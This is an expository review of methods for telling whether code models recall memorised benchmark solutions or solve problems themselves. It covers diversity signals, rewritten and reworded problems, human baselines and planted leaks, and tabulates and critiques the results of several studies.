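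Diversity tests need some randomness, but too much can stop a model from recalling the memorised code they are meant to detect. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generated 20,000 outputs without a prompt from CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters. They counted code as memorised if at least six consecutive lines matched the training data exactly, and found 40,125 such snippets. They then repeated the experiment with a temperature that started at 20, which makes the choice of token close to random, and fell to 1 over the first 20 tokens.

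The researchers sorted 381 memorised snippets from each experiment by content. A snippet could belong to several categories:

| Content | Ordinary sampling | High starting temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Code logic | 239 | 100 |
| Of which function definitions | 39 | 2 |
| Licence and copyright notices | 216 | 288 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that code logic is harder to memorise than licence notices, so a model stops reproducing it more readily as sampling becomes more random. Both columns cover only memorised snippets, so they show how the content of those snippets changed, not how much memorised code was lost overall. The prompt also affected what the model reproduced. When the researchers gave CodeParrot the first line of a function to complete, as a programmer might, 304 of 381 memorised snippets contained code logic.

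A starting temperature of 20 is extreme, but much smaller changes in temperature can matter for a long patch. In the earlier example of a memorised 60-token patch, a model that was 99% sure of each token reproduced the whole patch in about 55% of runs at temperature 1. If each token has a single alternative, the same model would reproduce it in about 83% of runs at temperature 0.8 and 0.3% at temperature 2, even though it has memorised the patch equally well in all three cases.

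*No Memorization, No Detection* reports a milder version of this effect. For the largest model, after full fine-tuning on ten copies of each leaked school mathematics problem, CDD's accuracy fell from 96% at temperature 0.8 to 72% at temperature 1.2.

### Does reinforcement learning hide exposure or reveal it?

A model can use a remembered solution without either signal showing it. A problem can leak into this stage of training without its gold patch, so gold similarity may stay low even when the model learns to repeat a solution. Code diversity is more likely to reveal the exposure, although CDD did no better than guessing when Tao and colleagues tested it.

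*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a diversity signal that CDD misses. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers. During training, the model's answers became more alike on all problems, but especially on those in the training data. For 45% of the training problems, its answers fell into at most two groups of similar reasoning, compared with 22% of unseen problems. For most training problems, the answers formed a few such groups instead of repeating a single answer.

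CDD compares every sample with one reference and allows at most five edits, so it is badly suited to long answers that fall into several groups. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure called Min-kNN Distance:

1. Generate 32 answers to the problem.
2. Calculate the edit distance between every pair, divided by the length of the longer answer.
3. For each answer, keep only the distance to its nearest neighbour.
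4. Average the 10 smallest of these distances. A low result suggests that the model trained on the problem.

If 10 of the 32 answers form close pairs, the score will be low however much the other 22 vary. Like CDD, the method needs only the text of the answers.

They tested it on four public models and on four models that they trained themselves on logic puzzles. Averaging their published AUC figures for each group gives:

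| Method | Public models | Models trained on logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Min-kNN Distance | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Self-Critique (Tao and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| CDD | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The second column is more trustworthy. For the public models, the seen problems came from the training data and the unseen ones from other collections, including difficult mathematics competitions, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing the collections. Perplexity may have scored well this way, since its AUC falls almost to chance on the logic puzzles, where the seen and unseen problems were of the same kind. Min-kNN Distance falls much less, so it probably detects exposure, though not reliably enough to judge a single problem.

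On a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning included programming, Min-kNN Distance had an AUC of 0.69 for code and 0.80 for mathematics. The evidence for code has the same weakness, because the unseen problems again came from different collections. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower AUC for code to the greater variety of ways to write a program.

New detectors also tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them. Self-Critique, for example, compares a model's uncertainty in two answers. On the same two base models and two kinds of logic puzzle, its average AUC was 0.66 in the paper by Tao and colleagues, which introduced it, and 0.50 in the one by Zhang and colleagues. Small differences in training or set-up may explain the gap. Min-kNN Distance also needs testing by other researchers.

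Min-kNN Distance worked better at higher temperatures, the opposite of the pattern for memorised text. Higher temperatures bring out the difference between problems where the model has a few fixed approaches and problems where it has many. A single temperature may therefore be a poor choice for an audit that has to cover both kinds of exposure. Rewording the problems hardly mattered, lowering the AUC from 0.72 to 0.71 on one model, so the model had apparently learned an approach to the problem rather than a response to its exact wording.

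Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning can also weaken the signals left by earlier training on leaked answers, while much of the gain in score remains. They also trained four existing reasoning models on mathematics and science questions with worked answers. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but CDD's average AUC on the four models was only between 0.50 and 0.56. The models wrote long chains of reasoning, and the wording was rarely the same from one attempt to the next. They also became more confident on similar questions they had not trained on, which suggests that some of the improvement was real learning.

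Exposure at different training stages can overlap, which makes it harder to detect. Tao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that their methods identified reinforcement learning data better when the problems showed weaker signs of exposure in earlier training. Public GitHub fixes may be among the harder cases, because models have often trained on the same projects before reinforcement learning begins.

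Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked for contamination in the numbers a model computes in its successive layers as it processes a problem, rather than in its answers. After reinforcement learning, the patterns in these numbers differed between contaminated and clean problems, and the differences grew from layer to layer. The method outperformed the output-based detectors they compared it with, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

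## Which comparisons separate recall from problem-solving more reliably?

To tell whether a signal indicates recall, we need to know how often it appears without recall. Newer issues provide one baseline, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that switching to newer problems also changes the tasks, so a gap in scores can't be attributed to memorisation alone. Other designs change less of the task, or control the model's exposure to the problems.

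### Making the remembered answer wrong

Researchers can rewrite a problem so that its old solution fails. In the username problem, a new issue could ask Django to keep accepting a final line break but to reject full stops. The correct fix would remove the full stop from the pattern and leave `$` unchanged. A model that still changed `$` to `\Z` would fail the new tests, and memory would be the likely source of that change because nothing in the new issue suggests it. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn clinical specifications into code, includes a probe of this kind that keeps the name of a famous clinical instrument but changes its rules.

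*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built a score on this idea, using 378 short Python problems from MBPP+ and 1,140 harder ones from BigCodeBench. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in each reference solution and adjusted the description to match, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original. For example, one MBPP+ problem is to convert a number to binary, so 8 becomes `1000`. The rewritten version reverses the digits, so 8 becomes `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original and failed the rewrite.

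Their Harmful Memorization Index multiplies two quantities:

relative accuracy drop = 1 − (accuracy on rewritten problems ÷ accuracy on originals), or 0 if accuracy rises

index = average similarity to the old solutions × relative accuracy drop

The similarity score averages the syntax-tree similarity and edit similarity between the model's answers to the rewritten problems and the original reference solutions. The index is this score multiplied by the relative drop in accuracy. If the similarity is 0.6 and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative drop is 0.25 and the index is 0.15. The index therefore stays low when a model reuses old code successfully, or when it fails with code that looks nothing like the old solution.

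However, both quantities are averages over the whole benchmark, so the similarity and the failures can come from different problems. A correct answer to a rewritten problem should resemble the old solution, since only one element has changed. If 60% of answers are correct with a similarity of 0.9, and the wrong ones have a similarity of 0.15, the average similarity is still 0.6 and the index is still 0.15, even though no wrong answer looks like a remembered one.

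Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a version that multiplies similarity by failure on each problem separately, using only problems whose original the model solved. In this example it would be about 0.04, assuming the model solved the original of every rewrite it got right. This version has a different bias, because a model with an 80% chance of solving any problem, original or rewritten, will fail 20% of the rewrites even if it recalls nothing.

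### Does the index measure memory or difficulty?

These are the results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. The smallest model solved too few BigCodeBench problems for a meaningful index.

| Parameters | MBPP+ accuracy, original and rewritten | MBPP+ index | BigCodeBench accuracy, original and rewritten | BigCodeBench index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.2% and 29.4% | 0.072 | 9.5% and 3.3% | – |
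| 1.5 billion | 57.7% and 45.5% | 0.060 | 22.8% and 9.6% | 0.144 |
| 3 billion | 62.4% and 56.1% | 0.019 | 31.3% and 16.5% | 0.140 |
| 7 billion | 68.5% and 62.7% | 0.024 | 38.0% and 19.7% | 0.130 |
| 14 billion | 70.4% and 67.5% | 0.011 | 39.0% and 24.6% | 0.084 |
| 32 billion | 75.1% and 77.3% | 0.000 | 44.0% and 27.0% | 0.114 |

Larger models usually memorise more, but here the index mostly falls as models get larger. The largest model did slightly better on the rewritten MBPP+ problems than on the originals, so its success on that benchmark cannot depend much on memorised answers.

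Memorisation does not easily explain the difference between the benchmarks. MBPP dates from 2021 and BigCodeBench from 2024, so models have probably seen more copies of the MBPP solutions, yet BigCodeBench has a much higher index. Similarity on BigCodeBench averaged only 0.27 for these models, and Zhang and colleagues say that a large drop with low similarity fits a general failure better than a return to the old solution.

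To check that the rewrites were fair, the researchers had four experienced programmers rate their difficulty. The programmers judged 91% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites to be about as hard as the originals, and the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier. The researchers also had GPT-5 reword the original problems without changing their meaning. In relative terms, rewording left accuracy unchanged on MBPP+ and lowered it by 5.4% on BigCodeBench, while the real rewrites lowered it by 11.8% and 45.9%, so wording explains little of the drop. But the rewritten BigCodeBench problems also needed new tests, while the reworded problems kept the original ones. Stricter or less clear tests could therefore account for some of the drop on BigCodeBench.

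Post-training also changes the index. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on four fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the other 228 problems. One version was trained on the reference solutions with supervised fine-tuning, and the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing all the tests.

| Training | Accuracy on originals | Similarity | Relative drop | Index |
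|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 25.9% | 0.19 | 37% | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.6% | 0.41 | 44% | 0.182 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.8% | 0.22 | 36% | 0.080 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes models more brittle and that reinforcement learning offers a better trade-off. They found the same pattern in two Qwen models. But for Llama, most of the increase in the index comes from similarity. The percentages imply that the fine-tuned model solved four more originals than the untrained one (63 against 59) and two fewer rewrites (35 against 37), differences that could easily be due to chance. If its similarity had matched the untrained model's, its index would have been only 0.085. Training on 912 solutions from one benchmark may simply have taught it that benchmark's coding style.

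The extra training did not include the test problems, so memorising their solutions during that training cannot explain the higher index. This supports the researchers' warning that the index does not show whether a problem or its solution was in the training data. The index is better suited to testing whether a model depends on a stored answer, because such a model should fail once that answer is wrong. A failed answer that closely copies the old solution is also evidence of recall. The method is fairly cheap, as generating these rewrites and two other sets of variants cost about $450, though people also had to check 1,518 pairs of problems.

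### When the new version is harder

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *AlgoBench*, started from 300 programming-contest problems and accepted a rewritten version only if the original reference solution gave wrong answers or exceeded the time or memory limit. This produced 598 variants. In a typical rewrite, a problem about summing parts of a fixed list becomes one where the list changes between queries, so the program needs a more elaborate data structure.

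Five older models solved 85.1% of the original problems and 53.6% of the variants on average. Much of that drop may be unrelated to memory, because many variants require a more advanced algorithm. The study's "trap rate", the share of wrong answers that reuse the old algorithm, is more informative because it measures how the models failed. GPT-4o's trap rate rose when Song and colleagues put the source problem in its prompt, so the measure does respond when a model has access to the old problem. But a model can also choose the old algorithm without remembering the problem, because it is the first method most programmers would try.

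A model that fails a variant may still be able to solve it. GPT-4o mini solved 44.3% of the variants when asked directly for code and 81.8% when asked to reason first. When answering directly, the model may have followed a familiar pattern that reasoning would have corrected, although reasoning first also helps with unfamiliar problems.

The new tests must also reject the old answer. In one knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, the models used a simple rule that does not always work, yet every sampled answer passed.

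A smaller change is to alter only the values in a test. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models code from a real project and one of its unit tests with the expected result hidden, then asked for that result. A tool then changed the test's inputs and ran it to find the new result, leaving the rest of the code alone. A model that repeated a memorised result would now be wrong. The benchmark has 858 of these questions from 14 projects.

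The models received either exactly the files the test uses or files chosen by keyword search, which could miss relevant code. The table shows the share of first answers that were correct.

| Model | Exact files, original and rewritten | Searched files, original and rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% and 65.0% | 58.5% and 57.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.6% and 58.8% | 54.1% and 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.8% and 42.0% | 36.0% and 34.7% |
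| Average of seven models | 58.3% and 52.9% | 46.8% and 45.6% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in scores with exact files to memorisation because all seven models did worse on the rewritten tests. The results with searched files make this doubtful. A model that lacks some of the code has more reason to rely on a remembered result, so the fall should be at least as large with searched files. However, it is only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 5.4 with exact files.

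The difficulty of the rewritten tests may explain the pattern better. Wang and colleagues' tool was meant to produce "a more complex test case", with edge cases and different types of data. Harder inputs would lower accuracy most when a model has all the code it needs to trace the calculation, and less when missing code would make it fail anyway. Researchers could test this by rewriting each test several times, sometimes making it simpler than the original, and checking whether accuracy still falls.

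Even a fair comparison of this kind would detect only remembered results, because a model could recall how the function works and use that knowledge on any input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changing inputs and outputs is not enough and suggest restructuring the functions as well.

### Comparing models with people

If researchers have many human solutions, they can measure how much those solutions overlap and use that as a baseline for a model's code. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, did this by comparing programs by their coding agent, Malena, with 1,350 human solutions to 30 competitions on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions.

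The study used Dolos, a plagiarism detector, to measure containment, here the share of the smaller file's tokens that also appear in the other file. It also recorded the longest run of matching tokens. A pair counted as suspicious only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of human pairs on both measures.

| Containment | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.008 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
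| Malena with human | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

None of the 924,750 pairs of Malena and human programs was suspicious, including the 62,207 pairs for the same competition. Those were only about 7% of the total, so the low median means little. Comparing human programs with each other only within each competition would probably have set a higher threshold, so the mixed comparison made it easier for a pair to count as suspicious. The lack of suspicious pairs is therefore good evidence that Malena did not reproduce long stretches of these solutions.

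The human baseline has a weakness: Kaggle participants publish their code and others build on it, so two human solutions can match because they share a source. One human pair in a hundred had a containment above 0.45, which seems high for independent work, especially as the pairs include solutions from different competitions. Shared code raises the threshold and could hide copying by a model. Malena's figures are so low that this hardly matters here, but it could matter for a model whose results were closer to the human ones.

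Brilliantov and colleagues also compared embeddings of solutions to the same competition. The median similarity between Malena's programs and human ones was slightly higher than the median among human programs (0.773 against 0.735), but the 99th percentile was lower (0.919 against 0.968). Malena therefore seems to use much the same methods as people, without the near-copies that recalling whole solutions would produce.

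Neither comparison can rule out that an idea was recalled. Late in its runs, Malena often turned to methods popular on Kaggle, such as pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own predictions for unlabelled data. Brilliantov and colleagues say that two runs with different underlying models independently rediscovered a form of this technique, but both models may have learned it from the same public discussions.

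The paper also argues that if Malena's solutions were mostly memorised, a model should do about as well writing a program in one reply as working as an agent. It did much worse in one reply, but this is weak evidence against recall, because a remembered method may still need debugging and adjusting to the data.

A human baseline would be especially useful for SWE-bench Verified, which keeps only one human fix per issue. Several programmers could fix the same issues without seeing the gold patches, which would show how often independent fixes match them. Annotators estimated that about 195 of the fixes would take under 15 minutes each, so three programmers could each complete all 195 in less than 150 hours of combined work, not counting the time to learn the projects. Comparing the model's match rate with the programmers' would test for recall in ordinary runs without requiring access to the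 model's training data.

### Rewording the same problem

If a model has memorised a problem and its answer as text, a small change in the wording might stop it from finding the answer, but the same change should hardly affect a model that understands the problem. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure "memorization advantage" in eight open code models on 19 benchmarks.

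The researchers made five progressively altered versions of each input by paraphrasing descriptions and renaming variables in code. They collected three answers to each version at temperature 0.3 and compared them with the reference (gold) answer. They ran the whole process three times, for about 45 answers per problem. The score is the largest fall in quality from one version to the next. In effect, this tests whether answers stay similar to the gold answer when the prompt changes.

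| Models and benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| StarCoder on APPS (programming problems) | About 0.8 |
| Most models on most code-writing benchmarks | Below 0.4 |
| All models on Defects4J (bugs in Java projects) | 0.2–0.4 |
| All models on other bug-fixing benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| All models on CVEFixes (security flaws) | Below 0.1 |

StarCoder's training data included two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest, but its score of 0.8 on APPS was far above its scores on the other benchmarks, including CodeContest. The method may therefore have detected one known exposure and missed the other, unless StarCoder trained on CodeContest without memorising it.

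Researchers have long suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes have leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues say that the low scores cast doubt on this and that models may have learned general patterns instead. But they also suggest that a model trained on very many copies of a problem may learn to tolerate small changes to it while still relying on memory, so a low score doesn't rule out memorisation. A high score doesn't prove memorisation either, because the model may just lack the knowledge to handle the altered version. On a task such as spotting security flaws, a model that gives the same verdict every time would score close to zero whether or not the verdict was right.

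Taking the largest fall also makes random variation look like memorisation. If the quality of a model's answers to the five versions happened to be 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the score would be 0.2 even though there is no overall decline. In an average, rises would cancel these falls. This may be why Djiré and colleagues found raised scores on MBPP for all their models, while Zhang and colleagues, who measured average accuracy, found that rewording MBPP+ did not lower it for any of the Qwen models they tested. The two studies also used different models and paraphrases.

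Rewording a problem is easy, even for outsiders, but it tests only whether recall depends on the exact wording. Changing what the problem asks for is a better test of recall, because a remembered solution will then be wrong in a recognisable way.

### Planting the exposure

All these comparisons leave it uncertain what the model was trained on. *No Memorization, No Detection* removes that uncertainty by planting leaks in the training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* reduces it by comparing copies of a model before and after exposure.

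In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, some with test data deliberately leaked into the training set and some without. They leaked only the problems, only the solutions, both in separate places, or each problem together with its solution. They measured how closely the models' code matched the gold solutions, partly with CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores token sequences common to most code.

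When GPT-2, a model with 150 million parameters, was tested straight after training on leaked problems and their solutions, its CrystalBLEU scores for writing code from a description were 14% to 85% higher than those of the model without the leak. The difference disappeared after further training on a large set of other examples of the task, so a model can train on a solution and later show no sign of it in gold similarity.

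Yang and colleagues could not retrain two larger models, LLaMA 33B and StarCoder, so they compared the models' results on code from their published training data with results on altered versions the models had not seen. When the models wrote code, gold similarity was 5.6% to 21.8% higher on the familiar versions, again only when the training data had kept problem and solution together. That would raise a similarity of 0.30 to between 0.32 and 0.37, a difference that could be visible in an average over many problems but would be almost useless for judging any one of them. The comparison also depends on the altered versions being no harder than the originals.

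The result for separate leaks is relevant to SWE-bench. A released copy of Django contains the corrected username pattern but not the bug report, so it resembles a leak of the solution alone. Most of SWE-bench Verified's gold patches are in a public training collection, but if the result applies here, many of them may have done little to raise scores. However, some problems and fixes must have reached models together, because Gemini 3 Flash could not otherwise have produced the username patch from the problem's identifier.

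Planted leaks also let researchers track a signal through later training, as Wang and colleagues did in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. For Llama 3.1 8B, CDD's average AUC fell from about 0.56 before reinforcement learning to 0.53 after 156 steps, so the signal was already weak before that training began.

Of these designs, only planting can test all four claims. The researchers know which problems the model was exposed to, they can prompt it for the solutions to check memorisation, and they can look for copies in ordinary runs to check recall. The difference in success between leaked and held-out problems measures how much the model depends on the exposure. The drawbacks are that the researchers must train a second model and that repeated leaks may make its memory unrealistically strong.

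A developer could make this comparison with a single model by writing a few hundred new bug-fixing problems, including a random half with their fixes in its next training run, and keeping the rest out. Random selection would make the two halves equally difficult on average, so any systematic difference in code diversity or gold similarity would come from training on one half. None of the planted-leak studies described here did this with fixes to real software projects, so the error rates of both signals on such fixes remain unknown.
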